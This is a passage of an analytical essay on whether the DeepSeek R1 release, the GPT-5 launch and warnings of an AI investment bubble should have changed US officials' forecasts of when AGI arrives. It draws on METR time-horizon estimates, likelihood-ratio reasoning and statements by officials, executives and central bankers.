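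Amodei thought the release gave no reason to change his forecast, which already allowed for falling costs. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in late January 2025, he called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He still expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, a higher standard than AGI, most likely in 2026 or 2027.

Amodei compared V3 with his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost "a few $10M's" to train. Costs were falling about fourfold a year, so he expected a model as good as Sonnet to cost a quarter as much a year later. He judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models by an amount equivalent to about a twofold difference in training cost, so the trend implied that it would cost about an eighth as much as they had. Amodei gave no exact figure for Sonnet, but if it cost $30 million, for example, the trend implied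 $3.75 million for V3, less than the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported.

The result depends on Amodei's assumptions. *Anthropic CEO*, an article on the Hugging Face website, objected that he had compared V3 with a newer version of Sonnet than the one whose age he cited. Without the factor of two, the trend predicts a cost of $7.5 million, so V3 was somewhat cheaper than expected. The fourfold rate was also a guess. In 2020 Amodei's team had estimated that better algorithms alone improved efficiency by about 1.68 times a year. At that rate, and with the factor of two restored, V3 should have cost about $8.9 million. If spending stayed level, DeepSeek would then have been about eleven months ahead of the trend.

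Amodei was not a neutral judge, since he ran a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend export controls, which an account of China succeeding with few chips might have undermined. But he did not dismiss DeepSeek. He told ChinaTalk that people were "way overreacting" to the cost, and that the real news was that a Chinese company had joined the handful able to build models at or near the frontier. He changed his view of the competition but kept the same forecast dates.

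Zegart said R1 had surprised markets, investors and the CIA, but none of the AI faculty at Stanford, who had followed DeepSeek for a couple of years. Her account of the CIA is second-hand, and she didn't explain exactly what the agency had failed to expect. But Ben Buchanan told Ezra Klein in March 2025 that the White House had been following DeepSeek since late 2023 and that he saw steady algorithmic progress in its work. Both accounts could be right, since Buchanan's small team may have known more than the rest of the government. Buchanan also had some reason to remember being prepared, because DeepSeek's success reflected on the chip controls he had worked on.

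Amodei could be right even though R1 surprised people, because a trend can be steady while most people fail to notice it. But his argument applies only to those who, like him, had already expected costs to fall rapidly and so had no reason to revise their forecasts. An official who had assumed that training would stay expensive learned from R1 that AI was progressing faster than they had thought, and should have considered an earlier date for AGI.

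### What the White House said

Trump spoke first, to House Republicans in Miami on the evening of 27 January. He called the release a "wake-up call" for American industries and said they needed to be "laser-focused" on competing. He thought a cheaper method would be good for America "if it's true, and nobody really knows if it is", as The Daily Wire's *Should Be a Wake Up Call* quotes him. He said American companies would also be able to get the same result for less money.

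Taken literally, that last remark implies no change to the AGI timeline, because companies that spend less to get the same result reach AGI no earlier than before. Amodei expected companies to spend just as much and get a better result. Trump had announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in AI data centres, only the week before, and nobody in the administration suggested shrinking it. He was probably talking about costs rather than how AI progresses.

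Sacks gave the most detailed official response. In a post on X reported by Quartz, he wrote that R1 showed the race would be very competitive and that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's executive order on AI. He said the order had "hamstrung" American companies with no regard for whether China would do the same. R1 alone doesn't support his conclusion about the order, which would also require evidence that the order had slowed American companies. Meyer also noted that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules of its own.

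On Tuesday 28 January Sacks told Fox News that R1 was comparable to o1, which had come out about four months earlier. He said America had "somewhere between a three and six month lead" but that the Chinese companies were catching up very fast. His range fits the gap between the two release dates, so he may have based it on them. He expected American companies to adopt DeepSeek's techniques, but thought they would still need a lot of chips and that data centres remained essential.

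Sacks therefore thought large investments still made sense despite the arrival of cheap models. He expected American companies to combine better methods with more chips, which would let them progress faster than they would with either alone. This might suggest that he now thought AGI would come sooner than he had before, but he didn't say so, and he may already have expected such gains.

Karoline Leavitt, the press secretary, took a question on DeepSeek at her first briefing the same day. She said the National Security Council was "looking into" the security implications, but she had no conclusion to report because its staff had only begun to look. She, too, talked about which country was ahead, saying Trump was confident of restoring American dominance. According to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI*, she also claimed that the Biden administration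 had "sat on its hands" while China developed the technology. Axios pointed out that Biden had repeatedly restricted China's access to advanced chips.

### A new lead but no new date

Officials probably revised their view of America's lead, though it is less clear that they kept their AGI timelines. Sacks criticised American companies for failing to realise how close their Chinese competitors were, and Zegart's description of Washington before R1 suggests that many officials had made the same mistake. But Sacks is not known to have given a figure for the lead before January, so we can't say how much his estimate changed. Jake Sullivan's October 2024 warning about the lead contained no figure either.

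No official is known to have given an earlier or later date for AGI because of DeepSeek between January and March 2025. Buchanan's March forecast came closest, but he had left office by then, and he presented DeepSeek as a continuation of progress he had been watching for over a year, not as a reason to change his expectations.

Officials' silence about AGI is only weak evidence that their expectations stayed the same. Trump, Sacks and Leavitt had no public AGI dates to revise. That week they were asked about China, share prices and stolen technology, and an official who had privately moved their AGI estimate from 2035 to 2030 could have answered all of these questions without mentioning the change. Amodei, by contrast, had published a date and made a point of saying that DeepSeek had not changed it.

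## The argument from GPT-5 that AGI was not imminent

American officials had responded to DeepSeek in January 2025 by talking about China, but after OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, two White House advisers commented on AGI itself. David Sacks wrote that people who had predicted a runaway AI were wrong, and Sriram Krishnan wrote that imminent AGI was now "effectively proven wrong". The evidence available that month supported much of what Sacks said about runaway AI, but it supported Krishnan's claim only if he meant "within about a year" by "imminent".

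### What Sacks and Krishnan wrote

Sacks posted about 600 words on X on Saturday 9 August, two days after the launch, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. The full text is in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote, using a dismissive name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. In his account, they had predicted a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would improve itself, leave the others in the dust and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He thought the opposite was happening, for these reasons:

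- The leading models cluster around similar scores on standard tests.
- Companies keep leapfrogging one another with new versions, which he said should not be possible if one of them had achieved a rapid takeoff.
- Models are specialising in areas such as coding, mathematics or personality, instead of one model becoming all-knowing.
- People still have to set a model's goals, give it context and check its output, again and again, before a business gets much value from it.

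Sacks concluded that power over AI was spread among competitors, which he welcomed. He counted five American companies working on frontier models, though Lichtenberg (2025) noted in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* that it wasn't clear which five he meant. He also called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself". Apart from his remarks on takeoff, he wrote nothing else about the prospects for AGI, and this phrase gives no date.

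Sacks was more careful in the rest of the post than in its opening. He praised the "strong improvement" in the top companies' models and warned that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". He added that the market might still shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended. He did not name GPT-5, referring only to "the latest releases of AI models".

Krishnan was much briefer and less careful. He wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong", and promised to write about it separately. One online aggregator places the remark in a 2026 interview, but Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) quoted it in full on 9 September 2025 in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, along with a reply that discusses GPT-5. Krishnan must therefore have posted it within about a month of GPT-5's launch, which limits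 the evidence he could have had in mind. He didn't say what he meant by "imminent", and the only reason Mowshowitz had heard for his view by September was GPT-5.

Since neither man is known to have given a dated forecast before, nobody can tell whether these posts were revisions.

### What OpenAI launched

GPT-5 was several models presented as one, so two people who had tried it could have used models of quite different ability. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model called GPT-5 thinking for hard ones, and a router that chose between them based on how complex a question was, whether it required tools, and whether the user had asked the model to think hard. Users who reached their limit got a smaller version, while those on the most expensive plan could use GPT-5 pro, which reasoned even longer.

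The router failed on launch day. Sam Altman wrote the next day that it had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had therefore "seemed way dumber" (Willison, 2025). Some people probably formed their first impressions from the fast model's answers to questions meant for the slow one. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also showed incorrect performance charts during its livestream, which Altman blamed on tired staff.

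On Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour that Thursday night, Quartz reported. The bettors were comparing OpenAI with its competitors. If OpenAI's chance fell because another company's model looked better, the drop fits Sacks's description of a close race but is very little evidence of when anyone will build AGI.

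High expectations made the disappointment worse. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) noted that GPT-5 had arrived much later than OpenAI first promised, while the company's leaders made increasingly large claims about AI. ITPro's *OpenAI thought it hit a home run with GPT-5* reported that OpenAI called the model a "significant step along the path to AGI" at the launch.

The name GPT-5 was also misleading. In the past, a new whole number had meant a bigger model trained with far more computing power. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that GPT-5 was not significantly bigger, and that OpenAI would once have called such a refinement something like GPT-4.5. If OpenAI didn't try a large increase in scale, the result can't show that large increases have stopped working. Mowshowitz added that the step looked small partly because OpenAI had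 released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but only one between GPT-3 and GPT-4. People who had used o3 in the spring had already seen much of the improvement.

GPT-5 solved 74.9% of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified, whereas DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1 had both solved about 49% in January's comparison. OpenAI used a subset of 477 problems, so the comparison is slightly rough, but that choice can't explain a gain of 26 percentage points. On Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test, GPT-5 scored 88%, up from 61.7% for o1. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 matched or beat experts in roughly half the cases on an internal test covering more than 40 occupations, such as law and sales. This test is closer to the definition of AGI than a coding test is, but OpenAI designed and ran it, and a job involves more than a series of separate assignments.

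### How long a task could GPT-5 do?

The measurement that commentators cited most was the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is not how long the model itself works. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

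METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to attempt them and records how long the successful ones take. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses estimates. It then has the AI model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. With an illustrative *β* of 1 and a horizon of 138 minutes, the model succeeds on 82% of half-hour tasks and 22% of eight-hour tasks.

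METR's first estimate of GPT-5's time horizon was 138 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 68 to 281 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The table shows METR's estimates in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Developer | First estimate | Re-estimate, January 2026 |
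|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | OpenAI | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| o3 | OpenAI | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 109 (48–235) | None |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 114 (56–215) | None |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |

METR had reported in March 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or more exactly every 196 days. OpenAI released o3, which had a horizon of 94 minutes, on 16 April, 113 days before GPT-5. At that rate, GPT-5's horizon should have been 94 × 2^(113/196), or 140 minutes. METR measured it at 138 minutes, so Transformer was justified in writing that GPT-5 fitted the exponential trend.

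But this depends on which trend one uses. Progress had recently been faster, and METR's data for models released from 2024 onwards give a doubling time of 109 days. On that trend GPT-5 should have reached 193 minutes, so it fell well short. Someone could therefore have argued that AI was slowing down, or that it wasn't, by choosing the recent trend or the long one. The confidence interval includes both 140 and 193 minutes, so METR's result couldn't show which view was right, though it did make a collapse in progress improbable.

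METR's later estimates of GPT-5's time horizon were higher than its first. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, to 214 minutes. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Even a 20% reduction would leave GPT-5's horizon at about 171 minutes, above METR's first estimate.

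These numbers are less precise than they look. METR estimated that only 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. It had human timings for just 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. An official in August 2025 didn't have the later figures and should be judged on the 138-minute estimate.

A long horizon on software tasks also falls far short of AGI. METR (2026) noted that models' horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve viewing and operating a computer screen. If that ratio held for GPT-5, its horizon on such tasks would have been between 1.5 and 3.5 minutes. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly explained, whereas office workers often have to find out what the task is and persuade others to help.

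Even if the trend held, it could not give a date for AGI. METR's extrapolation put a horizon of one working month at about 2030, but a model could do month-long programming tasks and still be poor at much else. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model allows for each doubling of the horizon to become easier than the last, and METR pointed out that changing this assumption alone can move the predicted arrival of an AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

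### Which of Sacks's reasons concern AGI?

Sacks was arguing against a fast takeoff with one winner, and he had fairly good evidence. METR first estimated the time horizons of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 at between 109 and 138 minutes, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals. If time horizons double every 196 days, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates is about 67 days of progress. If any of these companies had already begun a takeoff, there was no sign of it in the models it had released.

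The similarity of companies' models in August 2025 shows only that no takeoff was visible yet. In the usual scenario, the leader pulls away once its AI can do much of the work of AI research. Before then, people who expect a takeoff in 2028 and people who never expect one can both predict that companies in 2025 will have similar models. The similarity is some evidence against a takeoff, because a company with a large lead is more likely to start one alone, but it is much weaker evidence about the years that followed than about August 2025.

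Released models can also understate a company's lead over its competitors. OpenAI had an unreleased reasoning model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that summer. Mowshowitz quoted a reply to Krishnan arguing that OpenAI could have waited a few months and called that model GPT-5 instead. Altman had told reporters that the company had better models than it could afford to offer. We don't know how far ahead of its competitors OpenAI was in private, and Sacks didn't address the question in his post.

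METR, which tested GPT-5 before its release, provided better support for Sacks. It concluded that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to create risks by automating AI research, and it referred back to this conclusion in its report on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Because a takeoff requires such automation, METR's conclusion is more direct evidence against one than clustering, which is at most a symptom of its absence. However, the conclusion covered only small improvements and did not rule out a takeoff from a much larger model.

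Several companies could reach AGI at about the same time, so neither clustering nor leapfrogging is a reason to expect it later. Leapfrogging suggests rapid progress, because a company must build a better model to overtake the leader. If this happens every few months, the best model improves just as often. Competition may also bring AGI sooner by making each company afraid to slow down.

The specialisation argument is even weaker. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had improved in coding, mathematics, writing, health and image understanding, which is the opposite of specialising. Companies may also emphasise different strengths to attract different customers. And if one of them does specialise in coding, it will improve the skill that AI research depends on most.

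Sacks's only reason that bears directly on AGI is that people still have to direct the models and check their work. This was true in August 2025, and research supported it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers working on their own software projects took 19% longer when allowed to use AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools were making them faster. METR also gave a few of the trial's tasks to an AI agent, whose code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review. Both results concern AI systems older than GPT-5, but a time horizon calculated from automatic scoring clearly overstates how much work people can hand over to AI.

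GPT-5 was not AGI, and hardly anyone thought it was. How soon AGI might come depends on how quickly the need for human checking shrinks, which Sacks didn't discuss. METR's first estimates suggest that the time horizon grew about 26-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, in under two and a half years. The need for checking does not shrink in proportion, though, which would have been a good argument for a longer timeline. METR warned that when the horizon doubles, the model may need help half as often but will probably fail in more complicated ways, so a person takes longer to sort out each failure.

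His remark that models are "still at zero" in setting their own objectives is harder to assess. Most employees also work towards goals someone else chose. An AI that could do almost any cognitive task when asked would count as AGI under the usual definition, even if it never chose a task for itself.

Others gave better reasons for doubting that AGI was close. In a comment on Mowshowitz's article, Thane Ruthenis, who had used the latest models for mathematical research and programming, wrote that they were worse than expected at acting independently and understanding what they were doing. Ruthenis was "more sure" than ever that large language models would not scale to AGI. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thought existing models were clearly not AGI because they lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, but said nobody knew how hard this would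 be to fix. Both arguments concern what the technology lacks, so they don't depend on the failure of OpenAI's router or the complaints about the launch.

### How much can one launch change a forecast?

A likelihood ratio measures how far an observation should move a forecast. In this case, it is the probability of seeing a launch like GPT-5's if AGI is near, divided by the probability of seeing one if AGI is not near. To use it, we turn the forecast into odds and multiply:

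new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

These numbers are illustrative, since no official gave any. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 40% chance of AGI within five years, which is odds of 2 to 3. The adviser then judges that a launch as disappointing as GPT-5's is half as likely if AGI is that near as if it is not. Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio of 1/2 gives 1 to 3, so the forecast falls from 40% to 25%.

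That is a substantial change, but a claim with a 25% chance of being true has not been "effectively proven wrong". If that phrase means a 2% chance, or odds of 1/49, the adviser needs a likelihood ratio of about 1/33 to get there from odds of 2/3. A launch like this one would have to be about 33 times as probable if AGI is more than five years away as it is if AGI is nearer. If the chance of such a launch was 90% with AGI far off, it would have to be less than 3% with AGI close.

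It's hard to see how GPT-5 could justify such a ratio. A company five years from AGI could release a faulty router, present an incorrect chart or annoy its customers just as easily as a company fifty years from it. OpenAI's decision not to build a much bigger model is slightly more informative, since a company on the verge of AGI might have produced something more impressive in the 29 months after GPT-4. But a company with too few chips and an enormous number of users has good reason to offer a cheap model whether or not it is close to AGI.

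GPT-5's measured ability gives Krishnan's argument little support either. Many people expected AGI soon because they thought existing trends would continue, and GPT-5 roughly matched the long-run trend. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, thought that OpenAI had overhyped the model and mishandled the launch, but that GPT-5 was a reasonable improvement and "not much of an update" in either direction. This seems about right, though people who had expected a giant leap had more to revise, because the launch contradicted their prediction.

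Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Five independent observations with a ratio of 1/2 each have a combined ratio of 1/32, which is almost enough to take the adviser from 40% to 2%. But a hundred reviews expressing disappointment with GPT-5 mostly repeat the same observation, and a newspaper article about those reviews adds no new evidence.

Krishnan could have found some independent evidence. In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz, who rejects Krishnan's conclusion, judged in September that the prediction had failed. He estimated that AI was writing about 40% of all code, and 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. This led him to trust Anthropic's forecasts less, mainly those about how quickly people adopt AI. Another reader objected that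 Amodei hadn't made clear whether he meant code at Anthropic or everywhere. Even so, a failed prediction by someone who expects AGI soon is more relevant to that expectation than a faulty router is.

The right ratio also depends on what "imminent" means. GPT-5 was good evidence about the next few months because it showed roughly what OpenAI had ready. Someone who gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving within a year, and thought the launch was five times less likely if AGI was that close than if it wasn't, should have lowered that chance to about 1%. Mowshowitz accepted that Krishnan's statement was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year. But he objected to officials using it to support policies that would make sense only if AGI were decades away.

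Forecasters revised their timelines in the direction Krishnan favoured, but still expected AGI within a decade. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, the expected date for AGI moved from 2030 to 2033 during 2025, according to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*. That three-year shift was a response to everything that happened over that period. Even Gary Marcus, who used GPT-5 in the *New York Times* to argue that hopes of imminent superintelligence were a fever dream, thought AGI was probably eight to fifteen years away. He called the chance of its arrival by 2027 remote.

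### The argument over what Washington should conclude

The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution, agreed with Sacks. He said he was "quite pleased" with GPT-5 but thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios for AI, both destructive and utopian. This inference is sensible but limited. If AI were about to transform everything within a year or two, we would expect more startling models than GPT-5, so a merely good one should make that somewhat less probable. Cowen did not say how much less, and he was endorsing Sacks's argument about takeoff, not Krishnan's about AGI.

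Mowshowitz called the reaction to GPT-5 a "reverse DeepSeek moment". He argued that a combination of circumstances had led people to overrate R1 in January, and that similar forces led them to underrate GPT-5 in August. He considered GPT-5 thinking and GPT-5 pro the best available models of their kind, and worried that officials would wrongly conclude that progress had stopped.

The comparison with DeepSeek is good up to a point. Amodei had described DeepSeek's V3 as an expected point on a trend of falling costs, and METR's results put GPT-5 close to the trend of rising ability. Both times, people treated a release as a break in a trend when it was mostly a continuation. But observers who hadn't known about the trend did learn something. A minister who had thought China was years behind was right to reconsider in January, and one who had assumed from OpenAI's publicity that GPT-5 would be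 close to AGI was right to lower their expectations in August.

Altman told Congress in May 2023 that releasing models gradually gives people and institutions time to adjust. Transformer thought this had mostly worked, because impressive releases such as GPT-4 and o3 had made officials take AGI more seriously. But if officials judge progress by how impressed people are with the latest product, a release can mislead them, and OpenAI's choice of name can affect how urgently they prepare. Transformer feared that people like Sacks would be left with a "false sense of security".

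That warning assumes officials were paying attention to GPT-5. The White House had published its AI Action Plan two weeks before the launch, and *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), noted with approval that the plan did not mention AGI. Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, published the month GPT-5 launched, that developers were also becoming less fond of the term. GPT-5 may have given officials a convenient reason for a view they already held.

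Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology and national security policy on Biden's National Security Council, and was head of national security policy at Anthropic when he spoke to ChinaTalk on 4 September 2025. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, the interviewer asked what kinds of scepticism he met in Washington. He said some people were sceptical because a new model "wasn't everything I expected it to be". He added that "a data point of one" was not a great way to judge. He didn't name the model, but he probably meant GPT-5, which had launched four weeks earlier.

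Chhabra said Anthropic saw no significant slowdown in how quickly models were mastering standard tests and still expected "transformative capabilities over the next three years". He thought people should apply a healthy discount to this prediction, but said the consequences for national strategy would be large if they believed it was more likely than not, or 60% or 70% likely. He offered those percentages as examples of what someone might believe, so they are not quite his own forecast. Chhabra, a former official, was speaking for a company that sells AI and campaigns for export controls.

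Chhabra's objection to relying on one model is sound, but some of his own evidence was just as narrow. He said that Anthropic's engineers were using its coding model for about 90% of their tasks. That is one company whose staff build the model, and Chhabra acknowledged that the rest of the economy would take longer. He also reported doubts in Washington about the slow adoption of AI for uses like coding and its slow progress in manufacturing. These are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on how one product performed. They are reasons to expect AI's effects on the economy to come later, though AI could become capable of most work well before companies use it.

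The disagreement matters less for policy than its tone suggests. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quoted, argued that it makes little difference to most decisions whether AGI is more likely to arrive in six years or fifteen. He thought the chance of very rapid change within three years mattered more, and that a rise in that chance from 20% to 50% should alter a government's strategy. If so, an official could lower their forecast after GPT-5 and still have much the same preparations to make. In the illustrative case, the adviser who lowered their estimate of AGI within five years from 40% to 25% would still have reason to prepare. One who lowered it to 2% could reasonably leave most of the preparations for later, so it matters whether GPT-5 could justify so large a drop.

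## What talk of an investment bubble says about AGI

The autumn after GPT-5's poorly received launch brought warnings of an investment bubble, in which assets cost more than their future earnings will justify. People who talk about an AI bubble often run together three claims:

- AI companies' shares are overpriced.
- AI progress is slowing down.
- AGI is far off.

Whether AI shares are overpriced is a separate question from when AGI will arrive. An investor who expects AGI in 2029 might still refuse to buy AI shares because they cost too much. Another might consider the same shares underpriced, despite not expecting AGI until 2060, because they think ordinary AI will sell well.

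### Why share prices are a poor guide to AI progress

A share is worth the profits its owner can expect, with later profits counting for less. If a company pays out all its profits and they grow at a steady rate, the value of its shares is:

value = next year's profit / (*r* − *g*)

If investors demand an annual return of 8% and expect profits to grow 4% a year, a company is worth 25 times next year's profit, the same multiple the Bank of England reported for large American companies in October 2025. If investors start to demand 9%, its value drops to 20 times profit. It drops by the same amount if they still want 8% but expect growth of only 3%. Someone who sees only that the price has fallen by a fifth can't tell whether interest rates went up or the company's prospects got worse.

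Good news about AI can even lower share prices if it leads to higher interest rates. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the IMF's chief economist, noted in *An Unchanged Outlook Masks Complex Forces as the Policy Landscape Shifts* (2025) that the AI boom could push rates up by increasing demand across the economy. During the dot-com boom, the US Federal Reserve raised its rate by 1.75 percentage points in less than a year.

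### From a bubble to a longer timeline

To get from a bubble to a later date for AGI, one has to accept each of these steps:

1. AI shares cost more than AI companies' profits will justify.
2. They are overpriced because investors expect the technology to improve faster than it will.
3. AGI will therefore arrive later than forecasters have been saying.

There was reasonable evidence in autumn 2025 that AI shares were overpriced, although some officials doubted it. It is much less clear that investors were wrong about the technology. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee listed several things that could bring prices down, with different implications for AGI. The committee did not discuss AGI, so the implications in the second column are inferences.

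| Possible cause of a fall in AI share prices | What it would suggest about AGI |
|---|---|
| Disappointing progress in AI's capabilities | Later |
| Disappointing adoption of AI | Little, since businesses can be slow to use capable AI |
| More competition | Little, or slightly sooner |
| Shortages of power, data or materials | Later |
| Breakthroughs that change how much infrastructure AI needs | Sooner, if it needs less |

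The sell-off after DeepSeek's release in January 2025 is an example of the last row.

Investors may have been too optimistic about AI without expecting AGI. For example, they might have paid too much because they thought AI would take over most customer service by 2028. If they turn out to be wrong, they will have misjudged AI's effect on customer service, but they may never have had a view on AGI.

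Share prices contain some information. Investors have money at stake, and they may notice a problem, such as businesses cancelling AI subscriptions, before any test of the models reveals it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, with a 30% chance of a crash if AGI is that close and a 40% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3/4, so seeing a crash should lower their forecast to 43%. These numbers are illustrative, but it's hard to justify a ratio extreme enough to change the forecast dramatically. Someone who can test the models directly has even less need to infer their abilities from a share price.

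### The internet after the dot-com crash

The Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and did not return to its peak until 2015. Yet the number of people online worldwide more than doubled between 2000 and 2005. Investors had been right that the internet would change how people shop and communicate, but wrong about which companies would profit from it and how soon. The fall in share prices did not mean that online shopping was decades away.

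An AI crash is more likely to delay AGI than the dot-com crash was to delay the spread of the internet. The internet already worked in 2000, and people only had to connect to it, often through cables laid by companies that later went bankrupt. AGI doesn't exist yet, and it may require years of research and much larger training runs. AI chips also become outdated faster than cables. The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) warned that frequent equipment upgrades would squeeze profits and require a lot more borrowing.

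### AGI without large profits

AGI could also arrive soon but earn little for the companies that build it. If five companies reached AGI within a few months of one another, they would be selling nearly the same product and would have to compete on price. Most of the benefit would then go to their customers. David Sacks had described a similar market in August. Open-weight models such as DeepSeek's would push prices down further.

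*Powell says that, unlike the dotcom boom, AI spending isn't a bubble* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that economists at the bank Goldman Sachs valued the potential productivity gains from AI at $8 trillion to the American economy in today's money. The economists said it was less clear which companies would win. AI companies' share would be worth $3.2 trillion if they kept 40% of the gains, but only $0.8 trillion if they kept 10%. In the second case, investors who had paid for the larger share would have paid four times too much, even though the technology worked as they had hoped.

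### How a crash could delay AGI

A crash could slow progress by cutting spending on computing. When share prices fall, companies raise less money by selling shares, and lenders charge them more or refuse to lend. Developers then buy fewer chips, so they run fewer experiments and train smaller models than they had planned.

We can estimate the delay by extending the earlier calculation about DeepSeek. Suppose that AGI needs 1,700 times the effective computing power of today's best models, and that developers have been tripling their spending every year. The table shows how long they would take to reach AGI if they kept tripling it, and if a crash froze spending at its current level. It assumes that efficiency improves either fourfold a year, which is Dario Amodei's guess, or 1.68-fold, which his team estimated in 2020.

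| Yearly gain in efficiency | Spending triples every year | Spending stays level | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.0 years | 5.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 1.68-fold | 4.6 years | 14.3 years | 9.7 years |

If a crash froze spending, AGI would be delayed by a couple of years if most of the progress comes from better methods, and by about a decade if most of it comes from spending. These figures aren't a forecast, because nobody knows how much computing AGI needs. They may also understate the delay, since a serious crash could reduce spending instead of freezing it, and researchers with fewer chips would probably discover better methods more slowly.

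A warning of a possible crash should change an AGI timeline less than an actual crash would. If an official thought there was a 30% chance of a crash that would delay AGI by 2.4 years, the warning would justify adding about nine months to the expected date.

The effect also depends on how companies pay for their data centres. A company that uses its profits can keep building when its share price falls, but one that relies on loans may have to stop. In October 2025 Roytburg said companies were funding the boom mainly with their own cash, which would have limited the damage.

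### What central bankers and the IMF said

The Bank of England's committee thought a sharp fall in share prices could make it harder for British households and businesses to borrow. It also acknowledged that prices had risen partly because American technology companies had strong earnings that spring, and that prices could still rise or fall. The closest it came to AGI was a reference to "powerful AI models", and it did not say how powerful they would be or when they would arrive. In its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meetings* (2025), which covers the meetings of 25 November and 1 December, the committee gave a stronger warning about finance. It called the valuations of AI companies "materially stretched" and drew attention to the role of debt, but still gave no view on AGI.

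Fortune presented the Bank's October warning as following similar remarks by Altman and Jeff Bezos. The committee's record of that meeting cites neither of them and relies on ratios of share prices to earnings, so the warning does not depend on what developers had admitted.

Gourinchas warned in his October foreword that "lofty profit expectations" might not be met, which he said often happens with technologies that have many uses. But he also thought AI could make the economy more productive, adding 0.4% to global output in the near term under modest assumptions. So he thought AI shares might be overpriced even though he expected the technology to be useful. He did not mention AGI. A 0.4% gain is much smaller than what most people expect from AGI, but it was an estimate of near-term effects.

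The IMF thought a crash would do limited damage. Michael West Media's *AI investment boom could lead to bust, IMF warns* reports its October 2025 estimate that AI-related investment had grown by less than 0.4% of American GDP since 2022. The equivalent increase between 1995 and 2000 was 1.2%, and the end of that boom led to only a shallow recession. By January 2026 the IMF described IT investment as a share of GDP as broadly similar to dot-com levels. The two comparisons are compatible, because the first concerns the increase in AI investment and the second concerns the level of all IT investment.

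Jerome Powell, who chaired the Federal Reserve, was more relaxed. At a press conference on 29 October, a reporter asked him what would happen if technology investment suddenly contracted, and whether the 1990s offered any lessons. He replied that today's highly valued companies "actually have earnings", whereas many dot-com companies had been "ideas rather than companies", according to MNI's *Rough Transcript of Powell’s Press Conference on Oct. 29, 2025* (2025).

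Powell's answer was a little weaker than Roytburg's headline, which has him saying that AI spending isn't a bubble. When another reporter asked whether shares were close to overvalued, Powell said it was not the Federal Reserve's job to judge the price of any one asset. He also said he did not know how the investments would work out. His distinction doesn't settle whether there is a bubble, because a profitable company can still be overpriced.

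Powell came closest to discussing what AI can do when he talked about jobs in October 2025. He said that companies announcing layoffs often mentioned AI, but that he could not yet see an effect in new claims for unemployment benefits. He gave no view on AGI. Neither he nor Gourinchas cited Altman's remark about overexcited investors.

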